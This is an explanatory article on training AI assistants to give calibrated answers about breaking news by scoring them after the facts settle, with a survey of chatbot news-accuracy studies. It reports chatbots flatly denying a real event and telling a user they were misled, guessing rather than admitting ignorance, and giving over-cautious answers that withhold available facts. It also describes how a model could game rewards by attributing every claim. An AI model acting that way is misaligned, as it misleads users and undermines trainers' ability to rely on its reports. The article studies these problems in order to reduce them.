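# Training AI assistants on news claims whose truth is settled weeks later

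## The problem of answering before the facts are settled

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions about events that are still unfolding, mostly by searching the news and summarising what they find. Much early news consists of provisional reports, which are published claims that a source may still revise because nobody has established the facts. A claim here means one statement of fact that somebody can later judge true or false. Assistants have to answer before that judgement is possible.

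One way to train an assistant to answer before the facts are settled is to record its answers, wait until the facts are known, and then reward or penalise them. Researchers have tried this mainly on forecasts, such as who will win an election. The method might also teach an assistant how far to trust a first news report. It is harder to know whether delayed rewards make a model as tentative as the evidence warrants.

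### An invented example

The following case is invented. Fire breaks out at a factory one morning, and within an hour officials tell reporters that twelve people are dead. On day two they lower the count to nine, because three missing workers they had counted as dead have turned up alive. On day five police arrest a former employee, name him and say they suspect arson. In week three they clear and release him, because camera footage shows him in another town at the time of the fire. Investigators never find out what started it.

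Suppose that at each of these points somebody asks an assistant how many people died and what caused the fire.

| When | What the assistant can find | A fair answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hour one | One official statement, repeated by many outlets | Officials say twelve people have died. This is a first count and may change. Nobody has announced a cause. |
| Day two | A revised official count | Nine people died, according to officials, who at first said twelve. The cause is unknown. |
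| Day five | A police statement naming a suspect | Nine people died. Police have arrested a former employee on suspicion of arson, but no court has heard the case. |
| Week three | A police statement clearing him | Nine people died. Police have cleared the man they arrested. The cause is still unknown. |

The hour-one answer is fair even though its number is wrong. Twelve was the only figure published at the time, and the assistant gave the source and said the figure might change. Answering "nine" in the first hour would have been right only by luck, since there was no evidence for it. If the assistant had declined to give any figure until the investigation closed, it would have avoided error but been no use to someone with a brother on the morning shift.

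The number of outlets in that first row can be misleading. Thirty websites carrying the same official's statement are one source, so the assistant has much less evidence than it would seem from the number of search results.

Real news reports change in the same ways as the example. In May 2026, state media first reported that a gas explosion at a coal mine in Shanxi, China, had killed at least 90 people. About a day later, local officials lowered the toll to 82, explaining that the scene had been chaotic and the company's count of its workers unclear, according to Reuters. After an explosion at a munitions plant in Tennessee, authorities revised their count from 18 to 16, according to the German broadcaster DW. Suspects are also cleared, sometimes much later than week three. In *Charges Dropped Against Man, 20, Accused of Ohio Mass Shooting*, Anastasakos (2026) reported that prosecutors had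 dropped the charges against a man after he spent five months in jail. The article was labeled "mistaken identity".

### Wrong, superseded and open claims

An answer can go out of date because the report behind it was wrong, because the world changed, or because nobody ever settled the matter, but only the first of these is an error.

The claim "Twelve people died in the fire" was already false in the first hour, but the officials did not know that yet. A newspaper that printed it as fact may publish a correction, which is a notice that a detail it published was wrong. If the mistake runs through a whole article, such as a profile that presents the former employee as the man who burned down the factory, the paper may publish a retraction, which withdraws the article.

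The claim "Police are holding a former employee" was true on day five and stopped being true in week three, when police released him. This is a superseded claim, one that was true when made but is no longer true because of later events. Publishing it on day five was not a mistake. The police announcement in week three supersedes this claim and also shows that the claim that he started the fire was false all along.

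"An electrical fault caused the fire" is an open claim, meaning one with no verdict yet. A fire engineer may have suggested it on television on day three, and no investigator ever confirmed it or ruled it out. An open claim can be mistaken for one that proved true, because neither has a correction attached.

Researchers who study rumours have had to deal with the same distinction. In *Detection and Resolution of Rumours in Social Media*, Zubiaga, Aker and colleagues (2018) define a rumour as information that is unverified when posted, and they criticise some researchers for defining it as false information. Under their definition, a rumour may turn out to be true, partly false or entirely false, or may never be resolved. Their example of a breaking-news rumour is the reported identity of a suspected terrorist, which is similar to the example of the factory's former employee.

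Fact-checkers also keep these categories apart. Snopes, an American fact-checking site, rates an item "Outdated" when later events have made its original truth rating irrelevant, for instance because a legislature has repealed the law in question. Propaganda Critic's *Debunking Rumors With Snopes* lists this rating next to "false" and "unproven". The three ratings match superseded, wrong and open claims fairly well.

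A casualty figure can change because something new happened or because the earlier record was wrong, and comparing the old and new figures does not show which. Xinhua's *Philippine vessel fire death toll rises to 77, with 8 missing* (2026) includes both kinds of change in a single update on a ferry fire. The Philippine coast guard explained that one crew member had survived the fire but later died in hospital, and that four passengers on the ticket manifest had never boarded.

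Mislabeling claims harms training in two ways. If a trainer marks superseded claims as false, the model loses reward for statements that were correct when made, and learns to hedge about anything that might change later. Such claims need a date ("as of Friday, police are holding a man") rather than a hedge. If a trainer marks open claims as true because no correction ever appeared, the model gains reward for repeating things nobody confirmed, and learns to be confident when the evidence is thin.

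### Training by reward, and why a same-day grader falls short

A language model writes by assigning probabilities to possible next words and drawing from them. Much of its later training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to the same question and a grader, which may be a person, a simple program or another language model, scores each one. The training software then adjusts the model's internal settings to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable and answers like the low-scoring ones less probable. Over many thousands of questions, these adjustments build habits. The scores don't come with explanations, so if answers that state first-hour death tolls without caveats keep scoring well, the model will learn to state them that way, whether or not anyone meant to teach that.

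This method works best where a program can check the answer immediately, such as whether a sum is right or a piece of code passes its tests. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) notes that the need for immediate checking limits the method to tasks where someone can establish correctness at training time. That excludes the factory fire, because the facts are not settled by then.

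Suppose there are fires in two towns, and officials in both announce twelve deaths within the hour, in the same words and with the same amount of coverage. An assistant gives the same answer about each fire, and a grader scores both answers that afternoon. The next day, the count holds in the first town but falls to nine in the second. The grader had only the answer and the published evidence to go on, and these were identical in the two cases, so the scores must be identical too, apart from random variation. Even a more intelligent grader could not have told the true report from the false one, because the fact that distinguishes them had not been published yet.

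Turtel and colleagues make the same point about language models that act as judges. Such a judge re-evaluates the information that the answering model already had, and its biases and limitations can pass into the model it trains. If the judge gives higher scores to answers without caveats, the model learns to drop the caveat about a first count, and nothing in the training restores it. If it rewards caveats instead, the model learns to add them everywhere, even to claims that are not in doubt, such as that there was a fire.

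A reasonable objection is that a grader might not know whether this particular toll is right, but could know that early tolls are unreliable and reward caution for that reason. Some of this knowledge is easy to find. On the Media's *The Breaking News Consumer's Handbook* (2013) described misreporting after shootings as so predictable that the American radio programme's staff had developed a formula for covering it. A grader with that background would do better than one without it.

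Without records of how earlier claims turned out, a grader's reward for caution is based on guesswork, which training passes on to the model. Only these records can show whether first-hour death tolls change one time in ten or every other time, whether a suspect's name deserves more doubt than a toll, and whether it matters if the police or a neighbour supplied the name.

Same-day grading can still catch other mistakes that assistants make. A grader can check whether officials said twelve, whether the answer dropped an "at least", and whether an outlet had already published a newer figure when the assistant replied.

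### Keeping the answer and scoring it later

The alternative is to postpone the score. For the factory fire it would go like this:

1. In hour one the assistant answers from what outlets have published so far. That moment is the cutoff: nothing that appears after it may reach the model that is answering. The trainer stores the question, the answer and the evidence.
2. The trainer waits for the resolution, the later point at which fuller evidence allows a verdict on each claim.
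3. A resolver gives that verdict. The resolver can be a person, a fixed rule or a separate model, and unlike the same-day grader it has the later evidence. Its verdict on the old claim ("twelve people died": false) is a retroactive label.
4. The trainer scores the stored answer against the label, and the model is then adjusted in the usual way.

The person who asked still gets an answer within seconds, because only the reward is delayed. A trainer can avoid waiting weeks for the reward by using past events and hiding the later information from the model, which is known as replay.

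Turtel and colleagues base their training on this gap in information between the model that answers and the resolver. Their resolver is a language model that stays fixed during training. It reaches its verdict from the later evidence, without seeing the answers. The verdict can still be wrong, but a persuasive answer cannot influence it.

Scoring answers late can also be unfair. PolitiFact, another American fact-checking site, bases its rulings on when someone made a statement and what information was available then (Adair, 2013, *Principles of PolitiFact*). That is a sensible way to judge a speaker, and the table above judges the assistant's answers similarly. A retroactive label instead judges the claim with evidence that the assistant could not have had. If the trainer punished every answer containing a claim that later proved false, the fair answer in hour one would lose points for bad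 luck.

The solution is to score the assistant's stated confidence over many cases. Suppose one version of the assistant is 95% certain of the first toll and another is 70% certain. When the count drops to nine, both lose points, and the more confident version loses more. In the town where the count holds, the more confident version scores better. If 70 out of 100 such tolls hold up, a suitable scoring formula will give the 70% version the better total across the hundred fires, even though it did worse on most of them.

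Such training aims to make a model calibrated, so that the claims it gives an 80% chance of being true prove true about 80% of the time. If only 60% of those claims prove true, the model is overconfident; if 95% do, it is underconfident. A single answer can't show whether a model is calibrated, which is one more reason the toll at one factory teaches so little on its own. Calibration is also not enough to make an answer useful. If 70% of all early claims prove true, a model could give every claim a 70% chance and be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone tell which claims are more likely to be true.

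Answers about news seldom contain percentages. Instead, they use phrases such as "officials say" and "early reports suggest". An answer's provisionality is how tentatively it states a claim. The standard for percentages also applies to provisionality, which is appropriate when it matches the chance that the claim will turn out to be wrong. Attribution alone does not meet this standard, because "Officials say twelve people have died" remains true even if the count changes. The reader wants to know how many people died, and so needs some idea of how reliable the officials' figure is an hour into a fire.

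At best, a model could learn from all this how reliable reports tend to be, given their kind, age and type of source. Zubiaga and colleagues point out that a rumour classifier may have processed earlier reports about suspected terrorists, but the next case will most likely involve different people and names. Likewise, an assistant trained on reports of the factory fire will not learn from them how many people died in the next fire.

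The proposal comes from forecasting, where it is fairly natural. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes using outcomes as rewards as the most direct way to train a model to forecast events. News is similar in that "Will the official count still be twelve a month from now?" is a forecasting question, even though the deaths have already happened. But Turtel and colleagues train on events guaranteed to resolve by a set time, and the model assigns each event a single probability. An answer about the fire is a paragraph with several claims, and one of them, the cause, never resolves.

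Someone also has to decide how long to wait. Three weeks would be enough to clear the invented suspect. But in the Ohio case, a resolver that checked after three weeks and treated a pending charge as confirmation would have labelled the accusation true, and the model would have been rewarded for repeating it.

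## How assistants now answer questions about breaking news

An assistant that can search the web usually gets the details of the day's news right, at least when the question is accurate and comes with a list of possible answers. Without the list it does worse, and a wrong detail in the question can mislead it badly. Most published tests mainly measure whether an answer is right, not how confidently the assistant gave it, so they offer only indirect evidence of whether assistants treat early reports as provisional.

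### Questions about the same day's news

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots that could search the web on BBC reports the day they came out. For 14 days in February 2026, a language model wrote 25 questions a day from new articles by each of six BBC services (English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish), for a total of 2,100. Each question asked for one detail, such as a number, a place or a quotation, and offered five options.

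Four of the six assistants chose the right option more than 90% of the time. That is a large improvement on an earlier test of the same kind, where the best systems scored about 60% in 2022 and a little over 80% in 2024.

People who ask about the news don't supply five answer options, so the team ran one day's questions from April both with and without them. Average accuracy fell from 87% with the options to about 71% without them. The strongest chatbots in this comparison, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, lost 11 and 13 percentage points, and the weakest lost 22. The team's project page, *Commercial AI chatbots are becoming news intermediaries*, lists each chatbot's score. The last two columns of the table come from a separate test with misleading questions.

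| Chatbot | Right, multiple choice (14 days) | Right, in its own words (one day) | Right when the question held a false premise | False premises it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 78–79% | not tested | not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 79% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 82–86% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 75–77% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 65–66% | 19% | 36% |
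| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 45–47% | not tested | not tested |

The ranges in the third column reflect small differences in how three language models graded the answers. Gemini 3 Pro's figure in that column covers only 100 questions and leaves out Hindi, the language in which every chatbot did worst over the 14 days. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released newer models, so the ranking is out of date.

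The graders accepted paraphrases and rounded numbers, but they marked replies such as "I could not find this" as wrong, so admitting failure scored no better than making up a figure. This is a reasonable way to measure how often people get the detail they asked for, but if used as a training reward, it would encourage assistants to guess, because a guess is sometimes right.

Most of the errors came from the search. Suzgun and colleagues had three language models sort the 1,497 wrong multiple-choice answers by cause. In 39% of cases the chatbot had failed to find relevant material, and in another 33% it had found a different source on the same subject, with different details. When a chatbot found the right source, it almost always took the correct answer from it. The sorting is approximate, since all three models agreed on only about half of the cases, but another experiment also points to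 search. Accuracy on the North American questions dropped by 31 to 46 points when web search was turned off.

One of the published errors concerns floods in Morocco. BBC Arabic reported that the authorities had evacuated about 180,000 people from Ksar el-Kebir. GPT-5 found two articles that gave the number as 50,000, repeated it, and then picked the option "10,000". The articles may have been older, in which case 50,000 had been correct a few days before but was now out of date. Suzgun and colleagues attribute only 1.8% of errors to outdated information or confused dates, but they think the true share is higher because many such mistakes ended up in the "different source" group.

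Rewarding appropriate doubt might teach a model to state a number less firmly when its search has found two minor websites and nothing from the authorities. It can't make the search engine find an article it has missed.

### Judging whole answers

Journalists who assess complete answers find many more faults than a multiple-choice test does. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. The study found that the assistants misrepresented the news in 45% of cases, according to Voronoi, a site that publishes data graphics. An earlier BBC study found significant problems in 51% of answers and clear factual errors in a fifth, according to Tech.co (2025).

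These results are compatible with the scores above 90%, because a chatbot can pick the right number from a list and still misattribute a quotation when it writes a full answer. The broadcasters also looked at more than accuracy. The EBU report has sections on sourcing, missing context and opinion presented as fact, and it treats over-confidence as a separate problem.

Accuracy also depends on the subject. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* described a study in which Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 news questions. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error.

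### What counted as the right answer

Suzgun and colleagues took the correct answer to each question from the BBC article it was based on. They later fixed four entries in their answer key because of defects in the questions, such as two options with identical wording. They do not report checking whether the BBC had since corrected or updated any of the articles. If a chatbot repeated a figure that the BBC later withdrew, the scoring program marked the answer correct and gave no extra credit for warning that the figure might change.

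Estimating how many of the 2,100 answers this affects requires knowing how often such reports need correcting. Many of the details, such as the city that hosted a round of peace talks, were unlikely to change, but others were likely to. The school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, happened during the two-week test, and early reports of the death toll included a victim who had survived. A question about the death toll based on one of those reports would have had the wrong number in its answer key.

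Six days after that shooting, the death toll stood at nine. One of the published questions from that day was how many of the nine were children. The BBC's answer was six, and GPT-5 answered five. Five children died at the school and a sixth at home, so GPT-5 may have found a correct count for the school alone.

A question about the Super Bowl shows a different weakness in the answer key. The BBC had reported that 125 million people watched the half-time show, so the answer key counted 125 million as correct. Gemini 3 Pro chose 135 million, which it had found in reports of a record audience, and was marked wrong. Its search had also found a figure of 128.2 million from the ratings company Nielsen, but that was not among the options. If Nielsen's figure is the best one, the answer key and the chatbot were both wrong.

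The multiple-choice format also dropped some of the original reporting's qualifiers. Suzgun and colleagues acknowledge that "more than 34%" in an article could become "34%" among the options. If none of the options includes the qualifier, the question can't test whether a chatbot would keep it.

The test therefore measures how well a chatbot finds and repeats what a good news organisation is reporting that day. The results don't show whether the chatbots can tell which reports will turn out to be true.

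### Questions that contain a mistake

Accuracy fell most sharply in the study when questions contained a false detail. Over four days, Suzgun and colleagues altered one fact in each of 100 questions about North American news and added a sixth answer option, such as "insufficient information to answer". They tested four chatbots that had scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions from the same days. On the altered questions, scores ranged from 19% for GPT-5 to 70% for Grok 4, while random guessing would have scored about 17%.

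One question stated that Jesse Jackson Jr. had died at 84 and asked for his birth name. The man who had died was his father, the civil rights leader. GPT-5 gave the son's name and did not mention that the son was alive. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time across the 100 questions.

Spotting a false premise and choosing the right option were partly separate skills. Claude 4.5 Sonnet flagged 78% of the false premises but chose the right option for only 46% of the questions. Grok 4 flagged fewer but scored higher, because its searches often led it to the correct facts anyway. A flag helps the reader even when the final choice is wrong, because it warns them that something in their question doesn't fit the evidence.

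Suzgun and colleagues call these results suggestive, because the questions were all in English and a language model had inserted the errors in one particular way. But people naturally ask similar questions when news is corrected. In the invented factory fire, someone who stopped following the story on day five might ask in week three why the former employee did it. To answer sensibly, the assistant would need to notice that police had cleared him.

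Chatbots did better in a later test with false claims that were already in circulation. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment that the American broadcaster ran with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They wrote two questions about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them. One question was neutral about whether the event had happened, and the other assumed that it had. In July 2026 they put the questions to six chatbots, which rejected the false story about three quarters of the time. Some of the stories were months old by then, so refutations had had time to appear online.

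NPR also looked at where in an answer the assistant expressed doubt. One false story claimed that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, and credited this to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. Meta AI presented the story as the magazine's reporting and added in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. NPR did not count this as a successful answer. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that such caveats are better than nothing but doubted that they help much after several paragraphs of the false story.

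### Before and after a fact check

In February 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began testing assistants before and after the facts came out, which is closer to what delayed scoring requires. Shortly before publishing an article about a false claim, its reporters put a neutral question about the claim to ChatGPT, Grok and three versions of Gemini. They asked again once the article was online. In August the charity reported 39 major errors from the first five months, 33 before publication and six after.

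Most of the errors concerned pictures and videos. ChatGPT, Grok and a Gemini model treated a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair flight as real. Grok and ChatGPT said a video of a fire in Glasgow showed Tel Aviv, and ChatGPT added a street name and the date on which an Israeli outlet had supposedly first posted it. Both details were wrong, but such precision makes an answer look well researched.

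Many of these errors disappeared after the fact checks came out:

- **Repaired:** Every chatbot that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture corrected itself, as did those that had mistaken a Green Party campaign video for an election celebration. Grok and a Gemini model also corrected what they had said about a fake picture of burning ambulances and an invented confrontation in Parliament, respectively.
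- **Not repaired:** Two Gemini models still accepted a fake picture of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission. Grok still accepted an AI-generated protest video and a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant. Gemini 3.1 Pro continued to give the wrong year for a London march and to call genuine footage of a market fire AI-generated.
- **New:** Grok withdrew a false quotation it had attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, and then denied that he was the mayor.

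The corrected answers often cited Full Fact's articles. This suggests that the chatbots improved because someone had published a verdict, so people who ask in the first hour would not benefit. Full Fact recorded whether the early answers were wrong but does not report how confident they were.

Readers can't calculate an error rate from the 39 errors either, because Full Fact does not state how many questions it asked. Its reporters also chose claims they were about to debunk, so a chatbot that doubted everything would do well on most of them, though not on the market fire, where the footage was real and only the caption was wrong.

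OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used its developer interface, which differs from the ChatGPT most people use, and that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the image and video files. The second objection seems important because the test was mostly pictures, and a chatbot that can't open a link may have to guess what the picture shows.

Google objected that Full Fact had tested outdated models and had done so through a developer channel. Two of the six later errors came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest of the three versions that Full Fact tested. Google also said that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when the company tried them. But Google ran its check after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact checks were already available to search, so the check doesn't show what the website would have answered before they were published.

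### From refusing to answering

A few years ago, chatbots often avoided errors about the news by declining to answer. NewsGuard has repeatedly tested them with false claims taken from current news. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten chatbots declined to answer 31% of questions in August 2024 and none in August 2025. Over the same year, the share of replies that repeated the false claim rose from 18% to 35%.

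NewsGuard's audits sort replies into those that repeat a false claim, debunk it or give no answer, so the share of debunks must also have risen, from 51% in 2024 to 65% in 2025. Among the questions the chatbots answered, the share of false replies rose from 26% to 35%. NewsGuard presents the overall change as a decline, and it may be one for someone who believes what a chatbot tells them.

Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributes this to AI companies making their chatbots more willing to answer and connecting them to the web. NewsGuard argues that web access exposed the chatbots to sites that exist to spread falsehoods, and that the chatbots treated those sites as credible. The technology news site The Decoder reported that Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, debunked every false claim in August 2024 but a year later repeated nearly half of them.

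The size of the change is uncertain because the results vary widely from month to month. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reports a failure rate of 25%, down from 40% in June, counting both repeated false claims and refusals as failures. By January 2026, 11 chatbots were repeating false claims a little over 28% of the time in a test of only ten claims, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

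*Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (Novaknown, 2026) describes a September 2026 NewsGuard audit in which seven chatbots gave 168 answers about American elections. In 48% of the answers, the chatbot cited at least one site that looked like a local newspaper but had ties to a political group. Only one answer mentioned that a site was partisan. A citation helps readers judge a claim only if they know something about the source, and few people would recognise the name of a newspaper invented for a campaign.

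### Denying an event that had happened

In January 2026 some chatbots made the opposite mistake. American forces attacked Caracas on January 3 and captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later the magazine *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity also denied it and said any reports of a capture probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios.

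*Wired* attributed the denials to the age of the models' training data, which ended in September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT it used. The Tow Center's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2026) disputes this. Tow Center researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on January 5 and got the right answer because ChatGPT searched the web this time. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in the two days between the tests. More probably, the software that determines whether a question needs a search had classified *Wired*'s question as not needing one. Perplexity told *Wired* that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so used less computing power on it.

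Better search settings might have prevented both denials, but the wording was also wrong, because a model whose information ends in 2024 has no evidence about an event in 2026. It could have answered that it had no information about the event and had not checked the news. Instead, both assistants treated their lack of information as proof that the event had not occurred, and Perplexity also told a well-informed user that they had been misled.

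NewsGuard and Full Fact mostly test assistants with false claims, so an assistant that denied every claim would score well. A model rewarded only on examples like these could learn that surprising news is usually fake. To prevent this, its training would also need to include surprising reports that turned out to be true, such as Maduro's capture.

AI companies try to influence how much doubt their chatbots express by giving them standing instructions. Suzgun and colleagues compared the two sets that were public. Anthropic tells Claude to say when it is unsure of something it recalls, and to point people to web search for newer information. xAI claims in Grok's instructions that the chatbot's knowledge is continuously updated. The team does not attribute any difference in the scores to these instructions, because the chatbots also differ in training data and search systems.

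### How often models guess

Current models differ widely in how readily they guess when they don't know the answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the "hallucination rate" is the share it answers wrongly instead of saying that it doesn't know.

In November 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum setting didn't answer a question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 59% of the time and declined to answer the other 41%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the 59% rate, since only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more of the questions correctly. In late October, Artificial Analysis put the same rate at 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon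 and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

Google's two models show that a high rate of guessing is avoidable, although a model can also lower its rate by declining questions it might have got right, which makes it less useful. AA-Omniscience tests whether a model remembers settled facts. An assistant asked about a fire in its first hour has usually found an answer, such as an official count of twelve dead, and has to judge how likely that count is to change.

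## What a good provisional answer says

Suppose that in the first hour of the invented factory fire, somebody asks an assistant how many people died and what caused the fire. The assistant has found an official statement, which many outlets have repeated, that twelve people are dead. It has also found a post by a neighbour who heard a bang before seeing smoke.

A poor answer would be:

> An explosion reportedly caused this morning's factory fire, which killed twelve people.

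An over-cautious answer would be:

> The situation is still developing, and early information may be unreliable. I can't confirm any deaths or a cause. Official sources may have updates.

A good answer would be:

> Officials said at 9:40 that twelve people had died in the fire. This is a first count, and every report I found repeats that one statement. About three in ten first counts like this one change later. Nobody has announced a cause. Officials plan to give a new count this evening, once they have checked who was on shift.

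The poor answer gives the death toll as a fact and hedges only the explosion, with "reportedly". A reader can't tell that the toll comes from officials, while the report of an explosion comes from one person who heard a noise.

The over-cautious answer contains nothing false, so a grader that looked only for errors would not mark it down. But it leaves out the only figure that exists, and it casts doubt on whether anyone died, though nobody disputes that people did. It also tells the reader to check official sources for a statement that the assistant has already read.

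The good answer includes the source of the figure, the time, the chance that it will change and the event that should settle it. It also confines the doubt to the number and the cause, so the reader can see that the fire and the deaths are not in question. (The three in ten is as invented as the fire. A real assistant would need evidence for it.)

### Naming the source

When newsrooms have not confirmed a report, they usually attribute it by naming whoever made the claim, and they keep "confirmed" for what they have checked themselves. "Reportedly" is weaker attribution because it leaves out the name. The word could introduce a fire chief's statement or a neighbour's guess, which give a reader very different reasons for belief.

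The time belongs with the name. "Officials said at 9:40" warns someone reading at noon that there may be a newer figure.

An assistant that attributes a claim to a source can still seem to endorse it. *The Effect of Hearsay on Speaker Commitment* (Yates, van Tiel and colleagues, 2026) measured activity in the frowning muscle while Dutch participants read short stories. A character said either "Jack is a bachelor" or "I heard that Jack is a bachelor", and then added, "But he is married." Participants reacted less to the contradiction after "I heard", but they still reacted. Readers may likewise think that an assistant partly vouches for the twelve deaths when it writes "officials say", although a named official is a more definite source than unattributed hearsay.

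Attribution can also be a way to avoid blame. According to *Someone told me*, speakers who attribute information to somebody else reduce their own responsibility for it, and listeners seldom question the attribution because it is in the background of the sentence. A model could learn to do the same. If training penalizes false claims except when they follow "according to", the model can attribute everything, including the explosion, and never be penalized. To prevent this, the trainer has to score the claim inside the attribution.

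### A number or a phrase

"This may change" is a poor way to express doubt about a first death toll, even though it is true of most of them. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. One group also saw a range, from 10% to 34%, and another saw a warning that the percentage "could be somewhat higher or lower". The range slightly lowered trust in the number and had no effect on trust in the people who produced it. The vague warning lowered both. In a second study, of 2,309 people in Britain, a range again did little harm to trust.

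Vague warnings probably do worse because readers overestimate the uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* combined four experiments and found that a verbal warning increased perceived uncertainty about twice as much as a numeric range did. A reader told only that a death toll may change has to guess whether it might change by one or by fifty.

These results support saying "about three in ten first counts change" rather than "this may change", provided the assistant has a sound basis for the number. The range in the COVID-19 study came from published medical research. A made-up number would do more damage than a vague answer, because it looks like a measurement. Assistants could instead base the number on records of how earlier claims turned out.

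Fear of losing readers' trust is a weak reason to leave the doubt out. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, combined 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. Most of the studies used fictitious settings, so the effect could differ for an assistant that somebody uses every day. It may also help to explain that early figures, such as a first death toll, are routinely revised. Kerr and colleagues cite an experiment with a similar figure, a British GDP estimate. Telling people that statisticians would probably revise it as new information arrived did not reduce trust in the source.

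Hedges such as "probably" are imprecise. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, collected 560 hedged answers in seven languages. For each answer, native speakers estimated the lowest and highest confidence the AI seemed to have. English speakers' ranges averaged about 23 percentage points, and ranges were wider in most of the other languages. Italian and Hindi speakers read the weakest hedges as more confident than other groups did, while Japanese speakers read strong statements as less confident. An assistant that translates its usual hedges word for word may therefore convey a different amount of doubt in each language.

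Doubt also seems to help more when the assistant expresses it as its own. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes an experiment with 404 people in which "I'm not sure, but..." made participants less likely to agree with an AI system and improved their accuracy. "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. In the fire example, "every report I found repeats that one statement" helps by telling the reader what the assistant itself looked at.

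Hedging can make a claim more persuasive. In an experiment with 824 Facebook users, *Check the Report and Comments* found that hedged wording made unfamiliar health news seem more credible, and that people who found the news more credible were more likely to share it. Readers may take cautious wording as a sign of careful reporting. If so, "an explosion reportedly caused the fire" could spread the neighbour's guess further than a blunter sentence would.

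### Keeping the doubt in its place

The good answer doesn't mention the neighbour's report of a bang. *In Case of Doubt for the Speculation?* supports that choice. In six experiments, participants read headlines that presented an explanation for an event either as fact or as speculation still under investigation. Both versions raised belief in the explanation by the same amount. The assistant has to address the rumour if somebody asks about an explosion, but if nobody has asked, repeating it may do harm even with a hedge.

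Hedges can also weaken belief in confirmed facts. *When Linguistic Uncertainty Spreads Across Pieces of Information* (Brand, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2023) found in four experiments that speculative news, with words such as "might", could make people remember unrelated confirmed facts as less certain. An opening line about unreliable early information could therefore make readers doubt that there was a fire.

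Well-placed hedges can make people less likely to accept wrong answers. In one experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), the researchers put hedges on exactly the answers an AI partner had got wrong. People's acceptance of wrong answers fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of right answers hardly changed. Nobody can place hedges that precisely in the first hour of a fire, but the result gives some idea of how much it could help to place them better.

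Marking uncertainty in more detail is not always better. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that showing uncertainty word by word made people agree with an AI more often but did not make them better at detecting its errors. Showing it for each relation in the answer made them less likely to click links or search the web. One possible reason is that people assume unmarked text has been checked. For news, giving each claim its own sentence and source seems a sensible compromise, though these experiments did not test it.

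When a question is still open, the assistant only needs to say so plainly, as in "Nobody has announced a cause." Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, found that admitting gaps in knowledge slightly increased credibility, so this answer should do little harm to readers' trust in the assistant.

### Do models' words match their confidence?

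Hedging helps readers only if the model hedges more when it is more likely to be wrong. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) grouped two models' claims from memory by the hedge words they used. When the Qwen model wrote that it was confident or certain, it was right 80% of the time. With "I believe" or "likely" it was right 42% of the time, and with "not sure" or "possibly" 28%. Accuracy fell as the wording became less confident, as it should, but a reader would not expect claims marked "likely" to be wrong more often than right. The model used no hedge word in 67% of its answers, and 59% of those were right.

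A model might still use such words consistently, so that "perhaps" always stood for the same level of confidence, even an unusual one. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models for this in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* They asked each model every question repeatedly and measured its confidence in a sentence as the share of repeat answers that did not contradict that sentence. They then averaged this confidence for each hedge phrase the model used.

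Within one set of questions, the average confidence associated with a phrase predicted the model's confidence in new sentences using that phrase, with a typical error of 8 to 16 percentage points. On a different set of questions, the error rose to between 12 and 29 points, and for GPT-5 it rose from 11 to 26. A model that has learned to use "likely" well on trivia may therefore use it badly when discussing death tolls, which is a reason to train on news claims directly.

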